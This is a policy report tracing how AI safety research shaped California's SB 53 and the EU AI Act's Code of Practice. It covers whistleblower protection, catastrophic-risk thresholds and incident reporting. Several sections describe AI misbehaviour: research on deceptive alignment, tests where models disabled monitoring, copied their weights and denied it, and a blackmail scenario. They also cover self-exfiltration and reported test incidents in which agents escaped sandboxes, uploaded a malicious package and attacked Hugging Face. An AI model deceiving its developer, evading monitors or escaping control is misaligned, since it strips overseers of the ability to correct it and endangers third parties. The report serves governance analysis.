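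A colleague of hers who maintains the billing system notices charges suggesting that the company's agents have been renting outside computers for weeks, and he fears that they are out of control. He may have better evidence of a catastrophe than the biologist, but SB 53 doesn't protect him because he wasn't hired to assess that risk. Section 1102.5 protects him only if the company has also broken a law, for example by failing to report a critical incident, and he reports that violation.

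The definition therefore leaves the gap open for almost everyone outside the safety team. The requirement of reasonable cause already deals with baseless reports, although a company might argue that the safety team understands the risks and that the law shouldn't invite every unhappy employee to disclose secrets. The definition also lets a company that wants to avoid embarrassing reports limit who is protected by keeping its safety team small.

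If the biologist did the same work on the same model for an outside testing firm, she wouldn't be the developer's employee. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. Some contractors may still qualify, because California defines "employee" expansively, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). METR's evaluators inside Anthropic would be safer relying on their agreement with the company.

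SB 1047's final text extended whistleblower protection to contractors and unpaid advisers involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. SB 53 used almost the same phrase to restrict which employees are protected, and it excludes most of them.

The remedies are also uncertain. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees may seek damages for any harm. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds no compensatory or punitive damages in the statute and predicts lawsuits over what a court can award.

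SB 53 partly meets another of the letter's demands. It requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and to send its users monthly updates on the company's response. The signatories also wanted such a channel to reach regulators and independent experts.

### Why few people opposed it

The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent California lawmakers long letters opposing SB 1047 that said little about whistleblowers. At the June hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce's witness objected to the bill's thresholds, liability, penalties, shutdown requirement and new agency, but not to its whistleblower clause. She had only two minutes to speak, so the letters are better evidence of which provisions the industry opposed.

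When SB 53 contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the California Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 and the full Senate approved it 37 to 0.

AI companies probably didn't fight the whistleblower clause mainly because it added little to their obligations. It didn't delay releases or require tests, and the companies already had to obey section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. OpenAI had also just dropped its non-disparagement agreements under public pressure, and a company that opposed the clause after that would have looked as if it had something to hide. When asked about the clause, OpenAI pointed to its own policy of protecting employees who raise issues.

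The clause also appeals to people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, because they can support an employee's right to speak without agreeing with what the employee says. It also had advocates inside the companies. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed SB 1047 in September 2024, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

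The late cuts to SB 53 suggest that companies objected to the details more than to the principle. A legislator can vote for "whistleblower protection" and also change who counts as a whistleblower, with little public notice.

### Stuck in Congress, untested in California

The federal bill has a documented link to the OpenAI scandal. Grassley wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the company's agreements in 2024, and his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites that letter as background. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons' office, likewise says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from speaking to the government.

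The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has jurisdiction over the bill, to support it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that Cassidy's committee had taken no action on the bill by June 2026. That month Grassley and Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The June draft of the Great American AI Act included its own whistleblower protections, but Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that its successor, the FRONTIER Act, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

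Whistleblower protection has few opponents, but even its supporters may not make it a priority. In September 2026, a coalition that included two of SB 1047's sponsors sent Senate leaders its minimum demands for a federal law: binding standards, independent evaluation and respect for state laws. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". That ranking is defensible, since reporting a danger achieves little if no official has the power to act on it, but whistleblower protection is also the measure Congress could most easily pass.

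No employee is publicly known to have relied on SB 53's clause. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the law exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records act (LegiScan). An amendment proposed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised summaries of the reports every year, starting in 2027. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and the directive's protection against retaliation has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026.

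Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove retaliation, SB 53 would probably not protect her, because harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

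## Definitions of catastrophic risk and loss of control

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines which warnings a whistleblower can safely give, which dangers a safety framework has to address and much of what a developer has to report when something goes wrong. Many of the bill's supporters worried about a far larger danger, existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Writers on the AI safety forums took up the term, but it is little use in a statute. A court could hardly rule on whether such an event had happened, so legislators needed a definition based on harms that could be counted afterwards.

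### From extinction to 50 people

Researchers had also put numbers on catastrophic harm, but much higher ones than SB 53 does. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Milan Ćirković counted a disaster with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000. Shevlane and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on testing models, gave tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of extreme harm. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which a single airliner crash can cause, or more than $1 billion in damage.

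The safety groups lost little by accepting a lower death threshold, since a law that covers 51 deaths also covers 10 million. They also gained votes, because legislators who consider human extinction science fiction can still want to prevent a chemical attack.

SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, defined a "critical harm" as one of several listed disasters and a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to help cause one in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. Developers would have had to count abilities that appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring them out, which is how safety evaluators prefer to test. Wiener dropped "hazardous capability" and kept "critical harm" as he moved the bill from predicting what a model could do towards liability for what it did.

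The kinds of disaster on the list come from the Biden executive order. Calvin, whose group sponsored the bill, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was trying to "pick up where the Biden executive order left off". He named three dangers in the order: weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that cause havoc on their own and evade human control.

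The third danger predates the order. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that permitted "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Nearly four months earlier, a paper by Anderljung and colleagues had listed "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among worrying capabilities. The shared wording suggests much more strongly than the matching 10^26 that somebody who worked on the order had read the paper or a text based on it. It also makes it more likely that the number came from the same source.

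SB 1047 kept the idea of loss of control but defined it by the damage a model caused. Its third kind of critical harm was $500 million in damage by a model that acted autonomously and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Prosecutors are used to arguing about whether conduct is a crime, but the definition would not have covered a model that had escaped its developer's control and not yet caused damage.

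| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage | How the harm has to arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million | Weapon of mass destruction, cyberattack on critical infrastructure, autonomous crime, or something comparably severe |
| SB 53, March 2025 | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | Weapon of mass destruction, cyberattack, crime with limited human intervention, or a model evading control |
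| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | Much the same, including help with a cyberattack |
| SB 53, as signed | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control |

### Where the numbers came from

The source of the $500 million figure is unknown. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis shows that SB 53 included the figures of 100 people and $1 billion by March of that year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). One group of drafters may have copied the other, or both may have used the same template, but nobody has publicly explained either number.

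The change from 100 people to 50 is better documented. Winshell reports that at a committee hearing, Bauer-Kahan told Wiener that a hundred "seems like a lot" and asked where he had got the number. An amendment of 5 September, one of the few late ones that widened the bill, halved the number. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said of the threshold, "We had to pick a number." Bauer-Kahan's question probably led to the change, though nobody has confirmed this.

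Less noticeable edits narrowed the definition. The July text covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the signed law covers only a single incident. Suppose an AI agent stole $5 million from each of 300 companies over a year, for a total of $1.5 billion. The July text would have let the state treat the thefts as one scheme. Under the signed law, a developer could argue that they were 300 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

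The edit to the cyberattack clause may matter more. The July version's definition of a dangerous capability included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The signed law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directed a model step by step to shut down a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside this definition, however many people died, unless the model had also evaded its developer's or user's control, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it.

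Another part of the definition came from people who doubted claims about AI catastrophes. The Working Group advised legislators to consider "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the group's report, had argued for the same test in an earlier co-written paper on the debates over open models. SB 53 accordingly excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

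### Evading control

The clauses in SB 53 closest to alignment research concern a model's own behavior. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident in which a frontier model causes the required harm while "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 1047 had recast this danger as autonomous crime, and Wiener restored it in SB 53.

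The phrase resembles the one in the executive order and the 2023 paper, though "evading control" is too ordinary to prove copying. The route through SB 1047 is better evidence, because its sponsor said the bill took its categories from the order. The link to AI safety research is fairly strong at the first step, from the paper to the order, and weaker at the last.

### Deceiving the developer

SB 53 also lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. One occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

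In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a model in training might acquire a goal its developers didn't intend and realise that they would alter it if they noticed. It would then behave well until training ended or oversight weakened. For years this was a theoretical argument. In December 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research tested for related behaviour by giving models a goal and planting documents suggesting that the developers would replace or restrict them. Some models switched off a monitoring tool or copied what they took to be their own weights to another server, and some then denied it. The testers had set up the conflict, so the experiment showed that models could scheme this way, but not that ordinary training had given them a hidden goal.

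Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited this paper in their analyses of SB 53. They also described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. In July they wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", but in September they wrote only that it "indicated an intent to blackmail". They added that experts disagreed considerably about the risk from deceptive AI.

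These citations show that people working on the bill knew the research, but the deception clause was already in the text staff were analysing, and no drafter has named its source. This report therefore classes the clause as an earlier idea with no link shown. A link is still very likely, because few people outside alignment research were worried about models deceiving their developers.

The clause turns a theory about hidden goals into conduct that an investigator could look for in a company's logs. But it applies only if a model deceives the developer "to subvert" the developer's controls, so a company's lawyers could still argue that the model had merely made a mistake.

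### Models used inside the company

A developer's staff may use a new model for months before the public sees it, perhaps to write the code for its successor. Rules that apply only from release don't cover that period. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

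The Working Group's report, published three weeks before this duty entered the bill, warned that capable systems might deceive people, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms". It added that policies on internal deployment were common for other risky technologies. The phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" appears in both the report and the bill, and Wiener publicly credited the group, so this link counts as documented.

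The Working Group's source for the idea is less certain. In April 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on governing internal deployment. It warned that a misaligned model could do damage while helping with a company's own AI research, and it drew lessons from other industries. The report's timing and argument are consistent with the Working Group having drawn on it, but they show only that the idea was available.

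The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments. By September, the bill instead required developers to send them to the emergency office and exempted them from California's public records law. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups objected even to this requirement, arguing that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. The worry about theft is reasonable, since a report could describe a weakness in a model that nobody has fixed.

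### The duty to report incidents

All frontier model developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

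The Working Group had recommended this mix of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. It called the system "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine. American drug companies have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects, and the EU AI Act sets the same general deadline for serious incidents with high-risk systems. California's deadline could come from either rule, but no drafter has said so.

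SB 1047 would have given companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and so would the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. The same limit applies to European companies reporting a breach of personal data, and Congress chose it in 2022 for serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A short deadline helps officials contain an attack but gives the company less time to find out what happened. The Chamber's coalition complained that even 15 days might not be enough.

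The larger difference from these older systems is what counts as an incident. American aviation rules define an incident as an event that "affects or could affect" safety. An airline must immediately report certain failures of an aircraft's controls even if the plane lands safely. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so investigators can use these reports to find a fault before it kills anyone.

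SB 53 began closer to that approach. The July text, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The July text also covered loss of control that caused only financial or property damage, while the final law again requires death or injury. Under the final law, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed.

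Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told Winshell that whoever has a model's stolen weights can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag". Since 2003, California has required companies to notify residents when an intruder obtains their unencrypted personal data, whether or not anybody misuses it. SB 53 is therefore more lenient about the theft of a dangerous model than state law is about the theft of personal data.

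Some descriptions of SB 53 overlook this change. A press release from Wiener's office on the California State Senate website lists "loss of model control" among the events that developers must report, without mentioning injury. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, explains that governments need reports so they can step in before incidents become catastrophes. That is a good reason to require incident reports, but it fits the July text better than the law.

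### A test that reached the internet

In their November 2026 review for Carnegie, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that risks once considered hypothetical had since been documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily require a company to report such an event.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, where programmers get code for their own software. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what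 they had done.

Assume that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with more than 10^26 operations, since otherwise the reporting duty wouldn't apply at all.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the Mythos 5 upload qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No. The incident involved other people's systems, not the model's weights. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. A cyberattack without human oversight could be the right kind of event, but there is no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. |
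| Loss of control causing death or injury | No. Anthropic arguably lost control of the model, but no injury is known. |
| Deception of the developer, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | No. Anthropic found no concealment. |

On the known facts, Anthropic had no duty to report the upload as a critical safety incident, and it disclosed the episode by choice. Under the July 2025 text, Anthropic would have had to report the upload if it counted as a loss of control and cost anyone money to clean up.

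The deception clause might have applied if Mythos 5 had hidden the upload from Anthropic's monitoring. The exception for tests wouldn't have applied, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and this one tested hacking. OpenAI's agents, which used an unsanctioned message board before the Hugging Face attack in July, may have come closer to triggering the clause.

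Anthropic might still have to mention the upload in its quarterly summary on internal use, but the law only requires that summary to cover risk assessments and doesn't require it to list accidents. A less open company could have described its testing in general terms and left the incident out.

### The case for a high threshold

The drafters wanted a narrow law. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, which backed SB 1047, said the bill covered an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The campaign's page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, emphasised that existing models didn't have the abilities the bill addressed. For SB 53, Assembly staff wrote that a "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations".

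A threshold for harm is a sensible way to decide which dangers belong in a safety framework. Without one, a developer might have to plan for every bad answer from a chatbot, and its work on biological weapons could get lost among thousands of minor complaints. A high threshold also reassures smaller companies and makes it harder for opponents to portray the bill as a general tax on software.

The standard works badly for incident reports, which are supposed to provide early evidence. Wiener's drafters used nearly the same standard for both purposes, so the state may hear about a dangerous pattern only after people have been hurt. A practical argument for the standard is that AI agents misbehave often, and an emergency office that received every case would need many more people to read them.

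New York's original bill took a middle course. It would have required developers to report incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The Mythos 5 upload could well have met that test, but a chatbot's rude reply would not have. Developers would still have been the first to judge what the evidence showed, but the state could have challenged their judgement later.

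Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They list how to sort the incident reports as one of the choices the state has to make. Michael Chen, who co-wrote their report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

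## Researchers as drafters in the European Union

Chen advised California on its rules, then went to work for the office that runs part of them. The European Commission gave researchers a larger role in 2024, when it appointed outside experts to write the detailed rules for the most capable models. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act had said almost nothing about such models.

### A law about uses

The April 2021 proposal was modeled on the EU's product safety laws, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose. The Commission therefore sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, and added no new rules for most others.

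A model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, fitted this scheme badly because it had no single purpose. A software company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have had to meet the high-risk duties, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

In its August 2021 response to the Commission's consultation, the Future of Life Institute pointed out the gap and asked lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency and so drafted its compromises, proposed in November 2021 that general-purpose systems be excluded from the Act unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose. France took over the presidency and reversed this in May 2022, extending many of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Under the Czech presidency, national governments adopted a version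 of the French text on 6 December 2022 and left the Commission to work out later how the duties would apply.

Governments had already been arguing about general-purpose models for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT, six days before that vote, though ChatGPT is often said to have forced those models into the Act. The Future of Life Institute asked early for the Act to cover them and kept lobbying, so it may well have helped. But the presidencies credited nobody in their texts, and no link to the institute's earlier request has been shown.

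### Parliament after ChatGPT

The evidence is better for the European Parliament. In April 2023, weeks after the institute's pause letter, twelve members published a reply. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act. The twelve found parts of the letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they promised rules designed for foundation models, a Stanford term for large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

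That same month, more than fifty researchers and organisations, including Timnit Gebru, also urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. Parliament was hearing the same demand from two groups that disagreed about the reasons for it. Many in this second group worried mainly about discrimination and the power of large companies, and were impatient with talk of human extinction.

The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in evaluation, and design for "predictability, interpretability, corrigibility", among other qualities. "Corrigibility" is rare outside AI safety research, so somebody who had read that research probably suggested it. But Parliament didn't define the word, and a court might have taken it to mean only that developers could fix the model's mistakes. The final Act doesn't include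 it.

Companies were lobbying too. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, later obtained by *Time*, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Parliament's text didn't treat it as one, and instead gave foundation models a shorter list of duties. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, reviewed the published records of 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023. It found that 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The number of meetings is a poor measure of influence, but AI safety groups can have accounted for only a small part of what those officials heard.

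### The deal of December 2023

In September 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published a plan for tiers of duties that would be heaviest for the most capable models. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed its own tiers the next month. The timing suggests a link, but the Digital Services Act of 2022 is an older legal source, since it placed extra duties on the largest online platforms and already used the term "systemic risks".

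In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no fines at first. Eighteen months earlier, France had drafted the text extending high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. Since then, a promising model developer, Mistral, had emerged in France, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Germany also had a model developer, Aleph Alpha. The three governments said they wanted to regulate applications, not the technology itself, which was close to the Commission's original position and to the argument that SB 1047's opponents would make in California.

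Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, and developers of models with systemic risk would face the heavier duties tied to the 10^25 threshold. The deal included the code that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but as a way for developers to show that they complied with binding duties.

AI safety research is easiest to find in the Act's recitals. Recital 110 lists the danger of models "making copies of themselves" and refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is also in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit five weeks before the deal. The recital attributes the concern to "international approaches", and given the shared wording, the summit is almost certainly the source. AI safety researchers had done much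 to shape the summit's agenda.

### The people who wrote the Code

The Act required developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but left much undecided, including what a good assessment looked like. The Code of Practice would set that out. On 30 September 2024, the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Commission's AI Office named the experts who would lead the drafting.

Three people chaired the groups that wrote the safety and security chapter: Yoshua Bengio; Matthias Samwald, who studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford. Their vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper whose appendix had suggested 10^26, and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote Carnegie's review of SB 53. Almost a thousand people and organisations commented on drafts, and the AI Office held separate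 workshops for the companies that would have to comply.

This text connects researchers and rules more directly than any other in this history. The Commission published the drafters' names, so we know who brought the ideas in. Individual sentences are harder to trace, because the drafters also borrowed from company policies and answered thousands of comments. Three measures can be matched with earlier work.

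The first concerns how much risk is acceptable. In June 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They advised companies to decide how much risk they would tolerate, use that to set thresholds for a model's capabilities, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Under the Code, companies likewise define tiers of systemic risk in terms of capabilities. They may add estimates of the risk itself, and they must explain why they would accept the risk at each tier. Responsible scaling policies had used capability thresholds since 2023. The requirement that companies justify their tolerance for risk addresses Campos's complaint about the first of those policies.

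The Code also kept the condition for halting that California left out of SB 53. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The AI Office can examine and dispute that judgment.

The second measure is outside testing. CSIS points out that the Act doesn't require third-party evaluation and calls the subject controversial in Europe. In November 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had argued that outside scrutiny of models would fail unless testers had enough access, independence, resources and expertise. The Code generally requires independent testing before a company releases a model with systemic risk. A company may skip it if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if the company looks for qualified testers and can't find any. Because few such testers exist, companies could end up using the second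 exception often.

The third measure uses the most distinctive term, "self-exfiltration", which means a model's ability to steal its own weights and copy them elsewhere. Jan Leike, who then co-led alignment research on future systems at OpenAI, wrote an essay on the subject in September 2023, using the same word. The Code lists models, along with employees and contractors, as possible insider threats to a company's security, and names sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as a defence. A company must report a serious security breach, including self-exfiltration, within five days. SB 53 requires a report only if the breach results in death or injury.

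### From the first draft to the last

The first draft, of November 2024, listed six systemic risks for every company to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had removed automated AI research and discrimination from the compulsory list, leaving four risks. Companies could choose whether to consider many risks to fundamental rights.

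Benifei and other politicians who had negotiated the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, that they had never meant assessment of these risks to be optional. The final Code, published ten weeks late on 10 July 2025, partly addressed this complaint. Companies must assess the same four risks in every case, but they must also search for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. The Code keeps automated AI research as a capability to watch for.

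Other parts of the Code shrank. In the third draft, the drafters removed the second draft's indicators for measuring whether a company was keeping its commitments. The third draft still had a separate commitment on protection from retaliation, but the final text makes this protection one sign of a healthy company culture. The number of safety commitments fell from sixteen to ten, partly because the drafters merged some of them. Companies give the AI Office their full safety frameworks but have to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore learn less from the Code than from SB 53.

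The four risks that stayed compulsory are close to the ones that worried AI safety researchers most. The researchers who had campaigned about discrimination in 2023 helped get general-purpose models into the Act, but discrimination later lost its place on the compulsory list. The choice of chairs probably contributed to this, as did the companies, which wanted a short list and already tested for three of the four risks.

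### What signing means

Signing and following the voluntary Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must persuade the AI Office by other means. The Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act, not the Code, but it must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta had a point about outside testing, because the drafters had made it the normal rule when the legislators had left it optional.

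Developers' duties began in 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, 2026). Since then it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how a developer must give access to its model, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can answer preliminary findings before any fine.

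Researchers also have a role in enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Moës led The Future Society when it published its plan for tiers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's own 140 employees work on AI safety.

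### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models during tests.

Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One topic was whether developers ran their models in environments the models couldn't escape. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Its experts warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

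In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Neither company has been found to have broken the Act.

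### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Recital 25 explains that the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and applies the exclusion to work on commercial products as well as pure research. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, so the exclusion seems to cover them.

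Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks its drafters never imagined agents that escape during a test, and calls it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

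An unnamed Commission official gave the opposing reading. The official said the Commission won't police testing itself, but once a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The comparison is a reason for somebody to have the power to act, but it doesn't show that the Act grants that power. Under Article 2, the exclusion depends on whether the company has released the model, not on whether the model has harmed the EU market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI wasn't trying out a product on Hugging Face, so this exception doesn't help the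 Commission.

The Commission has a better argument based on which models were involved. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe the attackers as agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, the exclusion no longer covered its work on that model, and it had a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. That argument wouldn't apply to an attack by an unreleased model alone. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, similarly concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. Whether the same argument applies to Anthropic would depend on which of its models were on sale in Europe when the tests took place.

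A company might also lose the exclusion by using an unreleased model for its own work. Apollo Research argues that internal use generally brings a model under the Act, and that the separate exemption for scientific research covers only models built and used solely for that purpose. It relies partly on Recital 97, which says models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the recital also says the definition of a general-purpose model should leave out models used before release only for research, development and prototyping, so it can be quoted in support of either reading. An unreleased model that writes a company's code every day seems to be in service, but one that is only being tested for hacking ability probably isn't.

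Stanciuc also reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, so OpenAI would surely object to a penalty for it. If OpenAI's risk assessments were still inadequate after 2 August, the Commission could pursue that failure instead.

Scannell is probably right about a wholly unreleased model that a company is only testing, and the Commission has a good case if a released model was involved. The distinction matters because the Code's drafters, like most AI safety researchers, assumed that a model could be dangerous before release. They asked companies to use sandboxes and to stop development if the risk became unacceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it explains. If the Act doesn't cover pre-release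 testing, the Commission can't fine a company for breaking those promises during a test.

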